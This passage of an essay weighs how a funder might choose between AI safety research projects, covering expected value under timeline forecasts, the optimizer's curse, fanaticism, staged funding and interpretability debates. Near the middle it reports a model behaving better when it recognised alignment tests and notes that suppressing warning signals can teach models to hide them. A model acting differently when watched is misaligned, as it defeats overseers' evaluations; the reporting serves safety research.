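The last row is the only one where the available estimates all fall on the same side of the value at which the projects tie. The base probabilities are close to Kokotajlo's March distribution. Ord's distribution puts about 10% on the early scenario, 31% on the middle and 59% on the late, which makes the theory worth 0.156 and the monitor 0.092. The funder could therefore accept every other number in the comparison and still choose differently depending on which of the two forecasts she believes.

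She shouldn't read much into a lead of 0.151 over 0.128. But with the shorter timelines, the theory's benefit or its chance of success would have to be 2.8 times as large for the two projects to be equal. Someone who holds the November view needn't worry much about errors in the other inputs.

### Mistakes that change the ranking

The funder can easily count the timeline discount twice. The theory already scores zero in the early scenario, which has a 30% probability. If the funder then multiplies the theory's total by 0.7 "because AGI may come within three years", it drops from 0.128 to 0.090 and the monitor's lead grows from 18% to 68%. Double counting can also happen less visibly, if the mathematician's 10% already allows for running out of time. To avoid this, the funder should ask her for the chance of success assuming she gets her full six years.

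Averaging each factor separately causes a larger error here. The theory's average chance of being finished and usable is 0.20. The average share that others wouldn't supply is 0.56, counting it as 1 in the early scenario. Multiplying these averages by the theory's chance of success and its benefit gives 0.224, which would put the theory well ahead. The correct figure is lower, at 0.128, because the theory is most likely to be usable in the late scenario, where others are most likely to produce it anyway.

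The theory's chance of success may also be linked to its benefit. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the theory has an 18% chance of success if alignment is easy and 2% if it is hard. If alignment is easy, developers hardly need the theory, so its success is worth only 4. If alignment is hard, its success is worth 36. The averages are still 10% and 20, but the expected benefit before any allowance for timing is 0.72 instead of 2, the product of those averages. The theory's final value would fall from 0.128 to about 0.046.

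A funder who replaces the distribution with its median can get very different answers depending on how she uses it. If AGI is equally likely in each year of the middle scenario, the median is six and a half years away. If she treats the middle scenario as certain, the theory is worth 0.20 and the monitor 0.14. But if she assumes AGI will arrive in exactly six and a half years, the theory is finished six months too late and is worth nothing.

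### The optimizer's curse

Even if the funder avoids these mistakes, the project with the highest estimate will tend to be worth less than she estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when each estimate is unbiased, because an overestimated option is more likely to be ranked first. In the paper's illustration, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, an analyst estimates three alternatives that are all truly worth zero, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 too high. With 30 such alternatives, it would be about 2 too high.

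The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values are far apart. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced figures that had understated the curse. If the true values of the three alternatives are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the original paper's 0.22, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.21 and the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time.

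*The optimizer's curse* (2026), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, points out that a decision based on an inflated estimate may still be the best one available, even though the forecast of how well it will turn out is too optimistic. That holds if the estimates are about equally reliable. The funder's aren't, because she knows far more about the monitor than about the theory.

*The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, simulates a charity evaluator comparing 15 well-evidenced projects with 15 speculative ones. The true effects of both kinds come from the same distribution, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the evaluator's estimates have a standard deviation of 50 lives for the well-evidenced projects and 200 for the speculative ones. The project with the highest estimate is speculative 93% of the time,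 and the well-evidenced project with the highest estimate would usually have been better. Choosing only among the well-evidenced projects saves nearly twice as many lives as choosing among all 30.

The remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed is to pull each estimate towards a prior guess, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. The estimate gets a weight of

1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

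and the prior guess gets the rest. In titotal's example the weight is 0.8 for a well-evidenced project and 0.2 for a speculative one. With a prior guess of zero, a speculative project needs an estimate four times as high to tie. The adjusted ranking picks the better of the two leading projects about 75% of the time, while the unadjusted one was wrong about 70% of the time.

Those weights would reduce the figures in the funder's first calculation, which made no allowance for what others would do, from 0.215 to 0.172 for the monitor and from 0.40 to 0.08 for the theory. The correction alone would therefore have put the monitor ahead. But it assumes that foundational projects differ in true value no more than applied ones do. If the true values of foundational projects were four times as spread out as those of applied ones, both projects would get a weight of 0.8 and the theory would stay ahead.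 That seems quite possible in research, where a few results can be worth far more than all the rest, and titotal notes that a long tail of true values makes the curse weaker.

The funder can't observe either spread directly, so any correction adds errors. Errors that several projects share also shrink the curse, so a correction that ignores them is too large. The charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit adjustment for the curse, partly for reasons like these, but it does discount particular claims. It multiplies the estimated effect of deworming programmes by 0.13, because the main evidence for higher incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. As titotal warns, adding a general correction to this discount would partly count the same doubt twice.

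A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried about this problem in comparisons between AI safety research and cash transfers, where the gap in reliability is much wider than between the funder's two projects. The funder can still face the problem with only two proposals if someone picked them out of 30 because they looked best, since most of the selection then happened before she saw them. She should ask how many proposals that person turned down.

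### When the chance of making a difference is tiny

On these numbers, the monitor has about a 15% chance of making a difference that nobody else would have made. The theory's chance is 0.64%, or about 1 in 156. That is low, but people act on lower chances in ordinary decisions. The chance could be far smaller if the benefit of 20 stands for preventing a catastrophe, because even a correct and widely used theory might be decisive in only one case in a million. The funder would then have to decide whether to keep multiplying probabilities by benefits when the probabilities are that small.

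*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) describes a donor who can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly save one life or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that the research would let infinitely many happy lives exist. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100, and this would still be true if the bednets saved a billion lives. Philosophers call the willingness to give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a large enough one "fanaticism" or "recklessness".

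Most people find that verdict absurd, but similar reasoning appears in real arguments about priorities. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that a future civilisation could support the equivalent of at least 10^52 human lives. On that estimate, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh saving billions of people today.

There are two well-known ways to avoid fanaticism. One is to cap the value of any outcome, so that a larger prize eventually stops making up for worse odds. The other is to ignore very small probabilities, an idea that goes back at least to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714 and that the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended.

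*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the prize by ten and lower the probability by only 0.1%. Each swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and dies that night. Someone who refuses to end up there must either turn down one of the swaps, however large the prize, or deny that a series of improvements makes things better overall.

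Beckstead and Thomas don't think this settles the matter in favour of fanaticism, which conflicts with some very plausible principles when prizes have no upper limit. Fanaticism also implies that even the smallest chance of an infinite payoff outweighs every finite good. Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he finds the alternatives worse. If value has an upper limit, how much a further gain matters can depend on how much good the world already contains, so the right choice today could depend on events in ancient Egypt. He also distrusts the intuition against fanaticism, since people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance.

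Tarsney points out that humanity already has some substantial chance of surviving and a research project changes it slightly, so funders rarely choose between a sure thing and a tiny chance. To be useful to funders, a rule against fanaticism must also cover these small changes, but then it can make preferences circular. Suppose someone always prefers a sure gain of one unit to moving a 1 in 1,000 chance from a bad outcome to a good one, however far apart the outcomes are. She starts with 1,001 units in each of 1,000 equally likely states of the world, and is offered a trade that adds one unit in every state but takes 1,001 units away in one of them. She accepts, then does the same for each of the other states. After 1,000 trades she has 1,000 units in every state, which is worse than what she started with.

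A ceiling on value doesn't reliably favour the safe project either. If the funder thinks humanity will probably survive and do very well, saving one more life adds almost nothing to a world already near the ceiling, so she may still prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should settle for a middle position, that rationality requires neither fanatical preferences nor the opposite ones. On that view, the funder could either fund or decline a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of enormous benefit without being irrational.

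People may also play safe because they want to have personally made a difference. Hilary Greaves told 80,000 Hours that anyone who wants to be sure of that shouldn't work on extinction risk, because the chance that one contribution tips the balance is minuscule. But *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) argues that this kind of caution can make outcomes worse, especially when many people share it. Suppose 1,000 funders can each choose between a sure benefit of 1 and an independent 1% chance of a benefit of 200. If they all play safe, they achieve 1,000 together. If they all take the long shot, they achieve 2,000 on average and have about a 93% chance of beating 1,000, although nearly all of them will fail individually.

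Some long shots may deserve less patience than others with the same odds. *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, an unpublished draft by Kaczmarek, compares a stranger who promises to save a quadrillion people by magic with a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles next week. He thinks it is acceptable to ignore the stranger, because the promise could come true only if our whole picture of the world were wrong. Snow in Los Angeles is merely unlikely, so he thinks people should weigh the warlord's offer in the ordinary way. The theory is more like the snow, because mathematicians do sometimes prove hard theorems, and it could succeed without our picture of the world being wrong.

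The funder can therefore use expected value at a chance of 1 in 156 without taking a side on fanaticism. She has more reason to worry about a pitch that makes up for poor odds with a vast claimed benefit, since such claims are usually very uncertain. Suppose she corrects for the optimizer's curse with a prior guess of zero, and the errors are already much larger than the true differences between projects. A claim ten times larger, with ten times the error, then gets about a hundredth of the weight. It ends up worth about a tenth as much as the smaller claim, unless she has independent evidence that projects of that kind sometimes pay off on such a scale.

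## Committing in stages and spreading effort across people

In the worked comparison, the funder had to choose between six person-years of theory and six of monitor-building, but she rarely has to commit to all six at once. She could pay the mathematician for six months, review the results, and then decide whether to fund the other five and a half years.

### A half-year test for a six-year project

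Call the mathematician's direction sound if six person-years on it would produce a usable theorem, and suppose the funder gives this a 10% chance. The first half-year ends in a test that a sound direction passes 80% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. These numbers are illustrations, like the others in this example. The chance of a pass is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%

so the funder would stop about three such projects in four after six months. A pass raises the chance that the direction is sound to 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%.

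| | Fund all six years | Test after half a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost in person-years | 6 | 0.5 + 0.26 × 5.5 = 1.9 |
| Chance of a usable theorem | 10% | 8% |
| Chance per person-year | 1.7% | 4.1% |

Testing first loses a fifth of the sound directions, which fail by bad luck, but success per person-year rises about 2.5 times.

The test can also change which project the funder should choose. In the base case of the worked comparison, the monitor was worth 0.151 and the theory 0.128. Suppose she funds the test, continues with the theory if it passes, and otherwise spends the remaining 5.5 person-years on a slightly smaller monitor that is worth proportionally less. That plan is worth about 0.20, a third more than the monitor alone. It is still better than the monitor alone unless starting the monitor six months late would cut the monitor's value by more than half. But with the comparison's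 shorter timelines, the plan is worth 0.200 and the monitor 0.208, so she should skip the test and start the monitor immediately.

All this depends on the test being early and informative. If the test came three years in, success per person-year would be only 1.3 times as high as with no test. Some theories may have no informative early test. If sound and unsound directions each pass the test half the time, using it halves the funder's chance of success and she still spends 3.25 person-years on average, which is slightly worse value than funding the whole project without a test.

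A test that rewards quick results does more damage. A shallow project can often produce a demonstration in six months, while researchers on a deeper one are still working out their definitions. If 30% of sound directions and 40% of unsound ones pass, a pass should make the funder less confident in the direction, and success per person-year falls by about a third. The theory is more at risk of being wrongly rejected than the monitor, because its first steps may produce nothing that an outsider can see.

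### Writing the stopping rule in advance

A stopping rule needs an observation, a date, a judge and a next step. For the mathematician's first six months, the table gives a loose version of each and a version that would be harder to dispute afterwards.

| Part | Too loose | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | "Good progress on a definition" | Her definition of keeping a goal predicts which of 20 small networks will keep theirs after further training, and beats a simple rule of thumb |
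| Date | "At the end of the first phase" | 30 June 2027, six months after she starts |
| Judge | The mathematician | Two outside researchers with no stake in the grant, one of whom doubts the approach |
| Next step | "Review the options" | After a pass, two more years of funding; after a fail, one month to write up the notes, and the rest of the money goes to the monitor |

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from December 2025, recommends a similar rule for exploratory research. A researcher follows her curiosity for a period fixed in advance, then looks for an objective task that shows her insight is real, preferably with help from someone outside the project. The task can be as simple as predicting how a particular change will affect a model's behaviour. If she can't find one, she may explore for only one more fixed period.

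The team aims for two weeks, which is far too short for the mathematician. It says the period should be longer where feedback is slower, as in developing new network architectures. Two weeks can be too short even in interpretability. In one project the essay describes, researchers started with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to correspond to it. Google DeepMind thinks the group supervising that project can work under looser limits because it has early access to new frontier models and unusually good judgement about what to pursue. Most researchers could persuade themselves that they have good judgement too, so a funder who wants to allow an exception should write it down before the work starts.

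Extensions take a lot of effort. Suppose every project that fails the half-year test gets one more half-year and an independent second attempt. The chance of a usable theorem rises from 8% to 9.6%, but the expected effort rises from 1.9 to 3.2 person-years. That could still be worthwhile if good theoretical directions are scarce. A third attempt would add less than half a percentage point to the chance of a usable theorem.

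Stopping needn't be permanent. In Wu's search model, it is sometimes best to return to an abandoned approach. The funder can say in advance what news would make her reopen the project.

### Signs of sunk cost and rewritten goals

The funder can't recover money already spent, so it gives her no reason to continue. Progress does give her a reason, because it leaves less work to do. If the mathematician needs two more years to finish and now has only a 5% chance of success, continuing adds 2.5 percentage points per person-year, which is better than the roughly 1.7 from a new six-year project with a 10% chance. To an outsider, continuing for this reason can look the same as continuing because of the money already spent.

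To tell whether she is extending a project for its prospects or because of what she has already spent, the funder can imagine a stranger bringing her the same notes and the same request. If she would turn the stranger down, her reason is probably the past spending. It is also a bad sign if the team gives the same reason for every extension, or compares its results only with its own earlier ones and never with the simplest alternative.

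Rewritten goals are harder to spot, because good researchers also change their goals. The problem is choosing the goal after seeing the results. If the mathematician can pick whichever of five independent tests came out best, an unsound direction with a 20% chance of passing each test will pass at least one 67% of the time. A pass then raises the funder's confidence from 10% to only 14%, instead of the 31% it would reach with a single test chosen in advance. The remedy is to record the old goal, the new goal and the reason for the change, then test the new goal on evidence that nobody used in choosing it.

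### The case of sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers have had to make this kind of decision in public. At each step, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, most of which contribute to many concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept people could recognise. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling these tools to larger models as one of its two main goals.

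In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported trying to use the tools to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks that weren't in the detector's training data. They reasoned that if the features captured real concepts, a detector based on a few of them should work well on new jailbreaks. A detector that used one feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. A linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the raw activity, was nearly perfect on both.

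Training the autoencoder on more chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder did reveal accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which the team then removed. Smith and colleagues decided to pause basic research on sparse autoencoders but keep using them to investigate puzzling behaviour. They also thought the field had probably invested too much in the technique.

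In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise found that simple methods could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had first looked promising. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both studies, so the studies aren't fully independent. In an informal post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Promising results had misled them more than once, and the advantage disappeared each time they tried hard to build a strong alternative. Researchers less willing to look for one could have kept working on SAEs for years.

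Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the jailbreak experiment didn't test the main claims for sparse autoencoders. Even if they split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts, he wrote, a detector that used only a few of those concepts might not work better on new examples. He thought the result was stronger evidence about the limits of interpretability in general than about sparse autoencoders. He would rather test cases where people use their understanding of the features, for example to remove a model's reliance on gender when they have no labelled data that isolates gender.

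A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on several failed applications, a growing list of technical faults and the lack of convincing successes. If the tools were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't have been so hard to find a use for them. That is a fair reason to put less effort into them. Marks later accepted that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's computation should be much less optimistic about the tools, though he had never needed that much from them. The two sides could have had most of this argument before the experiment, by agreeing what a failure would mean.

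### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

By December 2025 the DeepMind team had dropped both a tool and the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It instead chose problems that seemed important for AGI to go well, and measured progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a goal involving future ones.

The team's main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. The method needed very little understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind acknowledges that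 the subtraction might have caused some of the misbehaviour instead of revealing it, but thinks this is unlikely.

Short timelines were only part of the team's argument for changing course. The team puts enough probability on AGI within two to five years to place special value on work that pays off by then, since it considers those the most important cases to influence. But it also says that frequent feedback would speed up research even if AGI were 20 years away, and that either reason alone would support some of its general approach.

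Four days later, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay defending the original aim. It argues that an alignment method is more likely to keep working on future systems if people know why it works. It also disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how a small language model does one simple task. By late 2025, the author and colleagues could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

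That is a large improvement, but the newer circuits come from models that the researchers trained from scratch to be easy to interpret. Nobody had yet shown that the method works on an existing model, although the author guesses that it could. The author also concedes that every current method scores zero on the strictest available measures of understanding, and that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the potential payoff justifies the attempt.

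One commenter made an argument about timelines that the essay mostly leaves out. Developers using pragmatic methods often find a warning signal and then select against it, which can teach a model to hide the signal. Deeper understanding might let them fix the cause. The commenter thought there could still be time to gain that understanding because AGI may be more than a few years away and AI could do much of the work. On that view, an agenda is promising if it could produce useful results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. A ten-year project kept 59% of its value on Ord's March distribution and 27% on Kokotajlo's, and would keep much less on the November forecasts unless AI researchers finished it early.

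*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) defended long-term science for a different reason. David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, compared pragmatic researchers to Venetian glassmakers grinding lenses for spectacles. Galileo used such lenses to build a telescope and impressed the Senate by spotting distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing useful to see, and found Jupiter's moons. A reader objected that Galileo hadn't looked up out of idle curiosity, since he cared whether the Earth moved, and Bau revised the text to say so.

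The Galileo story supports low-effort exploration better than it supports a six-year commitment, because Galileo already had the telescope. It is also remembered because he succeeded, while lens-grinders who found nothing are forgotten. Google DeepMind agrees that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to do it, but thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. The team is divided over how much priority it should get.

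Results from 2026 have given both sides some evidence. In February, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reported that the tools recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data. In other tests, random baselines nearly matched trained autoencoders. The artificial-data result is stronger evidence against the original hope than the jailbreak experiment because it directly tests whether the tools find the right features, although artificial data may differ from a real model's activity.

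In June, however, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called the tools valuable, though it asked readers to treat its preliminary notes like remarks at a lab meeting. Anthropic was also trying other methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), published in May, describes one that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic developed it partly because the output of earlier tools was hard to interpret.

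In July, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, made a broader claim about how language models work. It reports that a band of middle layers contains a special set of representations that the model can put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), is an outside commentary based on the neuroscientific theory that inspired the work. Dehaene and Naccache had discussed the findings with one of the researchers for weeks, and Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions, so their commentary isn't an independent replication.

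A supporter of ambitious research can say that this is the sort of general discovery basic science produces, and a pragmatist can answer that nobody had to reverse-engineer a whole model to make it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that judging research by downstream measures will squeeze out understanding. The year's results don't show that happening so far, at least at Anthropic.

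The evidence against sparse autoencoders as a route to complete understanding now looks strong, but the evidence against seeking it by any route is much weaker, because most of it comes from the failure of one family of tools. A funder could reasonably stop paying for better autoencoders and still support a small group trying something different, provided the group says what would count as failure.

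### Where the next researcher adds most

Google DeepMind claims only that the next researcher should probably be a pragmatist, which is compatible with some people continuing the ambitious work. The philosopher Philip Kitcher analyzed this kind of choice in his 1990 article *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. He pointed out that if every scientist works on the approach most likely to succeed, the community may do worse than if a few try something less likely. Adding people improves some approaches' chances more than others', so a community should compare how much one more person would add to each.

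Suppose a popular approach has a 50% chance of being sound and an unpopular one has a 10% chance, and each researcher on a sound approach has an independent 30% chance of making it work. Nine people on the popular approach have a 48.0% chance of success, and a tenth raises it to 48.6%. If the tenth person works alone on the unpopular approach, she has a 3% chance of success. The others would succeed anyway in some of those cases, so she raises the chance that at least one approach works by 1.6 percentage points. That is more than two and a half times what she would add by joining the popular approach, even though the unpopular one is five times less likely to be sound.

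The best split of ten people puts eight on the popular approach and two on the unpopular one, which gives a 49.8% chance that something works. An even split gives only 46.5%, so the argument supports putting a few people on the unpopular approach rather than dividing people equally among ideas. The best split improves on sending everyone to the popular approach by only about one percentage point. That gain would be much larger if the popular approach were less likely to be sound or if success on the unpopular one were worth more.

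Kitcher argued that scientists who want credit may spread out without anyone telling them to, because each person gets less credit when many share it. But a field may be too small for this to happen. If researchers on a successful approach share the credit equally, each of the ten on the popular approach expects 4.9% of the full credit, which is more than the 3% she would expect working alone on the other. With 20 people on the popular approach, she would expect only 2.5% and would do better to switch. In a small field, a funder may therefore have to pay someone to try the unpopular approach.

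She also needs to know how many people are working on each approach, and the available estimates are poor. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) puts pragmatic interpretability at 30 to 60 full-time researchers. Google DeepMind found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded, because many people discuss it without necessarily doing it.

Personal fit can outweigh all of this. In the example, the tenth researcher should stay with the popular approach if, assuming both approaches are sound, she is more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed with it as with the other. Differences that large seem common between people with different training. The mathematician might add almost nothing to a team that builds monitors, and few members of that team could continue her theory. Enthusiasm is weaker evidence of fit than a record of finished work, although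 Google DeepMind notes that people are often much more productive on problems they enjoy.

Kitcher's argument is much weaker if the approaches fail together. Suppose the unpopular approach can be sound only if the popular one is too, perhaps because both assume that networks represent concepts in a form people can read. The lone researcher then adds only about 0.1 percentage points, a fifth of what she would add as the tenth person on the popular approach. If instead her approach can be sound only when the popular one isn't, she adds the full 3 points. So before counting a project as diversification, a funder should ask what could make it fail at the same time as the other projects they fund.

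By that standard, ten teams working on ten kinds of sparse autoencoder may be little more than one bet. Google DeepMind found that related tools had similar strengths and weaknesses. Projects can also fail together because they depend on the same company's computing power or the same funder's patience, or because they all need AGI to arrive late. Timing is less likely to make the monitor and the theory fail together, since each is most useful on timelines where the other does badly.

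### When unusually novel research helps later work

So far, each approach has been judged only by its own chance of success, but a discovery can also make later research easier. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) models when this benefit justifies work far from what people already know.

In the model, all possible questions lie along a line, and their answers follow a Brownian path, a continuous random curve, so neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. A known answer therefore helps people guess the answers near it, but less accurately as distance grows. Guesses are better between two known answers because there is information on both sides. Halfway across a gap, the variance of the guess is a quarter of what it would be one gap's length beyond the last known answer. Knowledge is valuable because better guesses lead to better decisions.

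A discovery brings the greatest immediate benefit when it is at an intermediate distance from existing knowledge. A very close one improves guesses about few questions, while a very distant one leaves a wide gap in which guesses are still poor. Carnehl and Schneider call research beyond the best short-run distance a moonshot. It brings less benefit at first, but it gives later researchers a known answer on the far side of the gap, which makes the questions in between easier to answer. They illustrate this with proteins, whose structures biologists can predict better if they already know the structures of proteins with similar sequences.

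In the model, moonshots are worth the short-term loss if the funder is patient and research is neither very easy nor very hard. That seems plausible, since later researchers who find research very easy hardly need the help, and those who find it very hard may never fill the gap. The result is about distance from existing knowledge, so it doesn't support every project that is unlikely to work. If nobody could build on the mathematician's theorem, its novelty wouldn't have this benefit.

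Short timelines make patience harder to justify. A moonshot's benefit comes from the work people do after it succeeds, and the theory would take six years to develop before anyone could start filling the gap. If AGI arrives in year seven, human researchers will have had little time to do so. AI researchers might fill the gap much faster, but they might also have reached the distant result without her.

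A funder can support the mathematician by reducing her costs in advance or by rewarding a discovery afterwards. In Carnehl and Schneider's model, a forward-looking funder must offer rewards to get moonshots, even if the funder could cover all the costs. Otherwise the researcher, who chooses her own question, will pick one closer to existing knowledge. Six-month reviews could have the same effect. But a prize in 2033 wouldn't support her in 2027, and it is worth little to her if she expects AGI to come first. The funder could pay a salary in stages and add a reward for a theorem that other researchers actually use. Then reviewers would only have to judge at the first review whether the direction still looks sound, and the mathematician would have less reason to replace her hard question with one she can answer before then.
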